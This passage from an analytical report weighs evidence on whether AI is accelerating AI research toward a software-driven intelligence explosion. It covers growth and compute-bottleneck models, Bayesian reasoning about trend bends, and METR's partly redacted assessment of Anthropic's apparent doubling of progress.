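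The adjustments are at least as large as the gap between the image recognition estimate and the threshold, and they are based mostly on judgment. These numbers are compatible with both Forethought's conclusion that a software-driven explosion is "at least decently likely" and the opposite conclusion.

### When experiments need compute

The growth model treats research input as one quantity, but AI research combines thinking with experiments, and experiments use chips. If a takeoff multiplies the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips, the effect on progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

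The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labor can replace compute. When it is above 1, labor can largely replace compute. At exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, extra labor always helps but with diminishing returns. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total research effort, however much labor is added. The table shows how total research effort changes as labor grows and compute stays fixed, in an invented case where the two matter equally at the start.

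| Labor | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the threshold for explosive growth in each case. With an elasticity above 1, the familiar condition that r exceeds 1 still applies. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r times labor's share of research effort must exceed 1, so if labor's share is a third, r must exceed 3. With an elasticity below 1, growth can explode only if new improvements get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

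They estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and labor's share of spending fell, as one would expect if the companies could easily replace labor with compute. This interpretation gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

A second version of the calculation gives the opposite answer. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more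 experiments.

The data, 27 observations with one for each company and year, are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Research would then use 25% of the two combined, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time would. The second version also includes training compute as a control, so nearly the same quantity appears on both sides of its equation, which may account for much of the result.

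Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around the bottleneck. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and results from small experiments often predict those of large ones. AI systems could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers can always learn from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

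The evidence that many efficiency gains depend on scale counts against this. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better method helps only when there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, capability would stop improving if compute were fixed, no matter how good the methods became. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. If so, researchers with fixed compute might look for different methods and still make progress.

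### A rough estimate for the present

These models describe full automation. To estimate the strength of the loop while AI does only part of the research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, r, which they put at 1
- the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research productivity
- the ECI points gained when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, about 6.5

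Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. With the other two numbers fixed, this requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, that would be a nearly twelvefold increase. Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold increase, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. Even that estimate works out to 9% per point, which would put the product at a little over half the required value.

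Changing r can reverse this result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research input triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The 9% figure would then be enough. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

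The calculation is still more informative than the shape of the capability curve because it measures parts of the loop directly. It also shows that the loop's strength can change. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain from each point has been rising, so a loop that was too weak in 2025 could later become strong enough.

### Why the loop is invisible early

Suppose AI does a share f of research work in almost no time, and human researchers put all their effort into the rest. If f is 10%, a project takes 90% as long as before. In general, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

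The table assumes that the AI share starts at 1% and doubles every year. It applies the resulting speed-ups to the invented index from the earlier section on testing for breaks. That index rises 8 points a year, with a typical scatter of 3 points. In the last column, the AI share instead stops growing at 8%.

| Year | AI share of research | Speed of progress | Points above old trend | Points above old trend if AI share stops at 8% |
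|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.04 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.09 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.19 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 32% | 1.47 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.78 | 20.8 | 3.4 |

The two worlds are identical for the first four years, so no test of the trend in that period could tell them apart, even with perfect data. After the fifth year they differ by less than a point, well within the scatter of a single model. In the seventh year, one of them is progressing almost three times as fast as before.

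The AI share doubles every year in one world but stops at 8% in the other, so someone who could measure it would see the difference in year five, when the share in the first world reached 16%. Even then, they couldn't tell whether the doubling would continue. The last parts of a job may be the hardest to automate, and the share could just as well stop at 32%.

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, divided by the productivity lost to rising difficulty. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

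A feedback loop in AI research with a reproduction number slightly above 1 grows slowly at first, as an epidemic does. The delay before an improvement leads to better research also limits the speed. In Burtsev's model, a deviation from the trend can't grow faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of one year, the deviation takes at least 3.8 years to double, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Adding them makes overall progress faster, but in the basic model it doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself.

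Progress can therefore be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, or look ordinary with one. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark trend cannot show whether such a loop exists. Finding out would require measuring the feedback and the rising difficulty over several development cycles.

### The missing bend in Bayesian terms

Under Bayes' rule, how much the missing bend should change someone's mind depends on how likely a missing bend would be if a takeoff is coming, compared with if one is not.

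Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a later takeoff. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that match this belief, 300 have a takeoff and 700 never do. Suppose also that the graphs to 2025 show no bend in 90% of the takeoff worlds, because the takeoff starts later or is still too small to see, and in 95% of the others. Then 270 takeoff worlds and 665 others show no bend. The missing bend therefore lowers the chance of a takeoff only slightly, from 30% to about 29% (270 out of 935).

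If a takeoff instead had a 60% chance of being visible by 2025, only 120 of the takeoff worlds would have no bend, and the chance of a takeoff would fall to 120 out of 785, or 15%. The next table varies only this assumption.

| Chance that a takeoff would have been visible by 2025 | Chance of a takeoff after seeing no bend |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

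People who agree about every graph in this report can still draw different conclusions, depending on when they expected a takeoff. Someone who expected AI to be running research laboratories by 2024 should have become much more skeptical, but someone who expected this in the 2030s has learned very little, because they would expect the same graphs through 2025 with or without a later takeoff.

The calculation also depends on which graph lacks the bend. A curve of loss against compute has no time axis, and a bend in it is about equally unlikely whether or not a takeoff is coming. Its absence therefore leaves the 30% unchanged.

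Graphs of capability or efficiency over time can carry more information, but noise obscures much of it. Suppose that in half of all takeoff worlds, the pace of progress doubled in January 2025. By the earlier calculation, a test at the end of that year would have a 47% chance of detecting the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The overall chance of an alarm in a takeoff world is then 26%. If no alarm sounds, the probability of a takeoff falls from 30% to 25%, even though half of the takeoffs had already begun.

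Most published forecasts put the decisive changes after 2025, and none of those described here required a visible bend by the end of that year. In a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's research *Notes*, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts faster progress in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with superintelligence by 2030. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

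This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can protect a prediction by moving its date each time nothing happens. But a forecast of no bend until 2028 gets no support from the lack of a bend in 2025. If a forecaster names a date in advance, the absence of a bend becomes more informative once that date has passed.

### The case that the absence does count

The technologist Ramez Naam makes a detailed case that a takeoff is not close. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the argument in four points:

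- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Because of diminishing returns, each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less.
- Faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of acceleration.

Together these points are stronger evidence than the missing bend alone. If AI already wrote much of the laboratories' code and spending was growing several-fold a year, a powerful feedback loop should have had ample inputs. According to Naam, better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The line would then stay straight because growing difficulty cancels out AI's growing contribution.

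Naam compares the evidence with *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researchers and others in which self-improving AI leads to superintelligence by 2027. A missing bend can count against this scenario because it specifies a date and a steep path to that date. Slower progress by late 2026 is evidence against the scenario, but much weaker evidence about a takeoff in 2032.

His figure of five to ten can be checked against Cunningham and colleagues' formula, which his estimate of the loop's strength draws on. If r is 1, the formula gives a shortfall of that size when AI has raised research productivity by a total of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over 16 ECI points. If AI has raised it fourfold, the shortfall is less than twofold. The shortfall therefore depends mainly on how much AI now contributes to research, which the next section examines.

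The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that research has similar diminishing returns in many industries, with steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors requiring more and more research. Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found the same pattern in AI, where progress sped up but each unit of it required more research spending than the one before. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

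This is good evidence that q is above zero, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. Both sides of the debate accept that. But a takeoff depends on whether q is larger than p, and we can't determine that from rising research costs. Chip research, for example, needed more and more effort, yet Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips since 2006. Forethought warns that these figures may be too high, but they still show that ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1.

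Most public capability measures sped up in 2024, so Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration needs qualifying. It is more convincing as a claim about runaway acceleration, because the ECI record rose at a fairly steady rate after the 2024 break.

Critics of Naam's view reply that the loop's present strength is a poor guide to its future strength. Patel, whose argument Smith also summarizes, compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A graph of AI's contributions to research mathematics would have been nearly flat for most of that time. Patel expects the same pattern in AI research, because it also rewards persistence, wide knowledge and ideas that a computer can check.

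The comparison shows that a long flat period is poor evidence of a permanent limit, but it is less convincing about r. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, while a new training method may need a run that uses a lot of compute before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. If compute limits the number of such runs, AI could become as good at having ideas as it is at proving theorems and still be unable to test most of its ideas. Patel himself has argued that current models are much less productive than they could be because they lack some of the learning abilities that people have.

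According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree widely about whether scarce compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent self-accelerating progress. A laboratory could test this by giving some research teams extra compute and others extra AI labor, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Either test would reveal more about a takeoff than another year of data on the same trend.

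Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be making the same mistake, and that the debate needs better data. His argument is most persuasive against the claim that a takeoff is already under way. Extending it into the 2030s requires assuming that the loop will stay weak as AI takes on longer tasks.

The missing bend will be stronger evidence as time passes. In the automation example, suppose AI did 1% of research in 2023. Progress in 2025 would then be only 4% faster than without AI, and the large change would come in 2029. If AI had instead reached 1% in 2020, progress would have been 47% faster in 2025 and almost three times as fast in 2026. In that case, a graph with no bend would be strong evidence that the share had stopped doubling.

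### Why a bend would also be weak evidence

In the first Bayesian example, a bend appears in 10% of cases with a takeoff and 5% of cases without one. Seeing a bend would raise the chance of a takeoff from 30% to 46%, while not seeing one would lower it by only one point. This might suggest that the 2024 break was important evidence for a takeoff.

But the 5% figure depends on bends being rare without a takeoff, and the 2024 break makes this doubtful, because a new training method is enough to explain it. Suppose that such changes of method bend the trend in half of all six-year periods, whether or not a takeoff follows. Suppose also that, when a takeoff does follow, early feedback produces a visible bend in a tenth of the periods that would otherwise have none. A bend then appears in 55% of the periods followed by a takeoff and 50% of the others, so seeing one raises the chance of a takeoff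 from 30% to only 32%.

A sigmoid can produce the same appearance even when the method improves smoothly. For example, a new technique might have added 1 point to an index out of an eventual 100, and follow a standard S-curve in which the ratio of points gained to points remaining doubles each year. Its yearly gains would be about 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 17 points before they began to fall, so the record would look like accelerating progress for seven years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly notes that explosive growth may fit the early part of a curve very well before some limit takes over.

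Genewein and colleagues note that nobody knows where such limits would begin to slow the automation of AI research. We can't tell this from an upward bend, because the limits affect the curve only later. We would expect a rapid early rise both from a takeoff with a distant ceiling and from a new method that will be exhausted in three years.

Even proof that AI had caused a bend would not show that a takeoff would follow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose running cost has two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts cost the same at first, making one of them ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times cheaper raises it 1.98-fold. No further improvement to that part can raise the total gain above twofold. AI would have produced a real acceleration, but it would end once the other part dominated the cost.

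They expect this kind of temporary spurt where results are easy to check, such as when making finished models run faster. New model architectures are harder to check because they need large experiments. A bend caused mostly by faster software would therefore be weaker evidence of a takeoff than one caused by a steady supply of better architectures. Public capability scores do not distinguish between these two causes.

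The 2024 break matters for the timing of a takeoff, though it is weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate once AI took over research. If AI had to gain 30 more ECI points before it could do most AI research, this would take 3.6 years at the pace before the break and about two years at the pace after it. The faster pace would bring that date forward even if human researchers caused the whole speed-up.

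## Is AI itself the cause of the faster progress measured since late 2025?

AI is probably a major cause of the faster progress at Anthropic by October 2026, but nobody outside the company can check how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One detailed reply attributes much of the speed-up to extra compute for experiments.

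Attributing a speed-up to AI requires three things. The steeper slope has to last, since a single unusually large model can produce a one-off jump. Growth in training compute, staff and other inputs must not have accelerated enough to explain the change. Steady growth in these inputs can't explain it, because that was already part of the old trend. There also has to be evidence that AI did work that led to the better models.

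### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model in a tier above its Opus models. Anthropic tracks capability with the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, but the size of the upward bend in the trend line depended on where Anthropic placed the breakpoint.

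| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends mostly on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One high score at the end of such a short segment can make the line very steep.

Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. That trend, fitted to eight models through Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above it, was about five months ahead. A general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have raised both models' scores, so Mythos Preview's larger size is a simpler explanation for its jump. However, Opus 4.7 came out too soon to benefit much from research done with Mythos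 Preview, so its score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up later work.

Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and gave few details. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, it put AI's contribution "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall pace and said that AI helped mostly with engineering execution, not research judgment (quoted in Kwa, 2026). In April, then, there was a jump but no clear change of slope.

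### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR returned to the question with much better data. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic provided.

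Those scores still make it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time step and that the rate of progress never changed, because the newer internal models continue along the steeper line. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could make that argument. Adding the internal models raised the estimated ratio of the new slope to the old one from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. METR also recorded when each model became available to most employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

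| METR's analysis | AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate.

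METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Jared Kaplan later said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits this conclusion, although he did not give the yearly growth rate. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

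According to METR, AI mostly helps people do research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What the redactions hide

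Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that shaped METR's conclusions. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by Brinsa, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

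The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, and METR's evidence on algorithmic progress. The METR evidence would be especially useful because it does not depend on the scale of a capability index.

The unpublished evidence may not be decisive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain. METR's staff saw data that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen, so their numerical estimate of AI's share is a reason to take the claim seriously, although it is an expert judgment rather than a measurement.

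METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

### How firm is the doubling?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the pace of progress. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

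The baseline may also be too low. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the following period look faster. When METR includes other developers' models, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the earlier Anthropic scores are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The record score on Epoch AI's public index rose at a steady rate of about 15 points a year from late 2024 to mid-2026, which is another reason for caution. If Anthropic was behind the leading developers in 2025 and then caught up, its own line would get steeper even if the frontier advanced no faster than before. Internal models could also have moved further ahead of public ones during that time, and the change would then appear late in the public index.

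The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph under different assumptions. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to start benefiting from the model gave a slope 1.69 times as steep. On this reading, part of the apparent doubling was a one-time gain, and progress ran at perhaps 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 before reaching about twice that rate. These informal refits use a published graph with large error bars, but they show that the data could contain both a jump and a steeper trend.

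dprkay also found that the line for Opus models alone had become steeper than the line for Mythos models, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes can't last. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic trained newer Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would let the smaller models catch up without any faster progress at the frontier.

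Like the public measures, the AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers can be checked, so progress may have sped up less in open-ended work, such as deciding which research question to pursue. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer questions can distinguish the newest models. Kinniment and colleagues report the same difficulty with public models, whose abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly but getting harder to measure.

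### AI, hiring or more experiments?

Anthropic staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring.

Hiring could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic's research staff began to grow faster or new hires were much better than earlier ones. METR had headcount data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is evidence against the hiring explanation, but outsiders can't repeat METR's comparison.

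Increased compute for experiments is a stronger alternative explanation. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company can keep its large training runs on trend while running many more small experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, because extra chips for experiments become more valuable when AI lets researchers write and test more ideas.

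Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes research labor K times as productive and the company responds by multiplying its experiment compute by K. Software progress then becomes K times as fast, with labor supplying 55% of the gain and compute 45% on a logarithmic scale. The same split divides the 80% that METR assigns to AI into 44% for AI's direct help to researchers and 36% for the added compute. If progress became 1.9 times as fast overall, the direct help alone would have made it only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

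This split depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Chips are scarce, and a chip used for experiments is unavailable for training or for paying customers, so Anthropic may not have increased experiment compute by the full factor of K. If experiment compute grew only as the square root of K, AI's direct share would be about 57%.

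Faster revenue growth may have given Anthropic the money for more compute, which could speed up research even if AI models did none of the work. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

METR's figure and Tadepalli's can both be right, because they apply to different questions. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had less reason to expand its experiments, so AI may also have caused the extra compute. This supports using the higher figure to estimate what would have happened without AI. The lower figure is more relevant to predicting a software-driven takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, because in that case the company could not respond to better AI by adding compute.

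### Anthropic's own threshold

The cause matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its own models, defines a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The July 2026 version sets two conditions for meeting it, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

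Anthropic's public and private statements about this threshold differed in August 2026. The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two in its private report and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

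METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic later said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

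Her conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimates are right, but both conditions may not be met. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR's baseline is the average over 19 months that included a slow stretch. A higher baseline would reduce the ratio. It is also less certain that the second condition is met if much of the gain came from extra experiment compute.

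### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than twofold. She estimates their speedup at roughly tenfold, using a three-step argument.

First, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra growth in effective compute must come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

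Next, she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods, a Cobb-Douglas model with exponents of one half. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, researchers have to become four times as productive to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as productive to triple it. Finally, faster discovery uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required productivity gain rises the longer the acceleration lasts. She estimates that the required gain is about tenfold, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

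The table shows the first two steps for different rates of earlier efficiency growth. It assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that AI doubles the growth rate of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The last column drops the assumption that experiment compute continued its earlier trend.

| Earlier efficiency gain per year | How many times as fast methods must improve | Labor uplift if experiment compute stays on trend | Labor uplift if experiment compute rises in step with labor |
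|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 11-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.8 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 7-fold | 2.7-fold |

Cotra's calculation is sound given its assumptions, but the result falls to about threefold if Anthropic gave its faster researchers proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens her inference more than it weakens METR's 80% figure.

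The third step is even more uncertain. Suppose that efficiency normally triples each year and that methods have improved at twice that pace for six months. Efficiency would be 1.7 times as high as on the old trend. If r, the return to research, is 1, each percentage gain in efficiency makes further progress harder by the same percentage. Researchers who needed a fourfold uplift at the start would need a 12-fold uplift after six months and 36-fold after a year to sustain that pace. If r is 2, they would need only a sevenfold uplift after six months and 12-fold after a year. Tenfold is within this range, but so are numbers several times as large.

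The size of the measured acceleration is also a reason to suspect that the AECI overstates it, or that its points no longer correspond to the same growth in effective compute. If efficiency had been tripling each year and training compute growing 4.5-fold, effective compute was growing 13.5-fold a year. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale means growth of about 180-fold a year. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold, better methods would have to supply a 40-fold gain each year, up from threefold. Such a large change is possible, but it would need strong evidence.

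Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees said in October, when they put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold on average. They were voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Cotra's estimate could easily have been 3-fold or 30-fold under other reasonable assumptions. Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold.

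A tenfold uplift also means more than having a team ten times as large. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines uplift by how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to match the benefit of AI assistance. Greenblatt wrote there that even a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview was very unlikely by this definition.

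### What Anthropic's code output implies

Kwa, a METR researcher, uses the amount of code that Anthropic's employees produce to estimate the uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this increase but warns that it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output Y as a combination of code c and other work w, such as planning and analysis:

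Y = c^β · w^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and code output rises eightfold while other work stays constant, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The total gain barely depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers will spend less time coding once AI speeds it up, so for code output to rise eightfold, AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast. The time they save goes to other work, and the total gain is 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so the same rise in output reflects a smaller speed-up per hour, and the total gain is 2.91-fold.

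Code quality matters more. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra length lowers the estimate to about twofold. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5-fold from coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree. Including AI's help with planning, analysis and writing would raise the figure.

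Kwa's post also gives code output for the two earlier quarters, which helps show when any speedup occurred. The next table applies his simplest model to each quarter, then uses Greenblatt's formula to convert the result into a speedup in software progress, assuming experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress |
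|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Coding agents could therefore explain only a small part of a doubling that began in October 2025, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. The agents' effect was much larger by mid-2026, but still too small to double overall progress, because training compute also drives capability. If compute stayed on trend and efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, software progress 1.8 times as fast would raise the overall pace only about 1.4-fold. Better models after June, AI help outside coding, extra experiment compute or an error in the AECI could explain the rest of the doubling.

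Kwa compares the 1.8 figure directly with Anthropic's twofold threshold, and so concludes that a researcher uplift of about 3.5-fold would be enough to reach it. Cotra requires a higher uplift, partly because she first separates software progress from overall capability and partly because she allows for rising difficulty.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Researchers' impressions of their own productivity are a poor substitute for such calculations. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown itself is out of date, because the developers had little practice with the tools and the models were much weaker than those of 2026, but the trial still shows how far impressions can differ from results.

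In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers gave a median estimate that AI had made them three times as fast. They estimated that it had increased the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. A person may finish many more tasks without producing proportionally more value, because AI makes it easy to do jobs that were not worth the effort before. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025 and a 2-fold gain in March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain in March 2027.

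Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The October figure of 12-fold comes from an even less formal poll. It can support the claim that AI was helping employees much more than in the spring, when a similar poll gave a figure of fourfold, but not a precise estimate of how much.

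### OpenAI and Google

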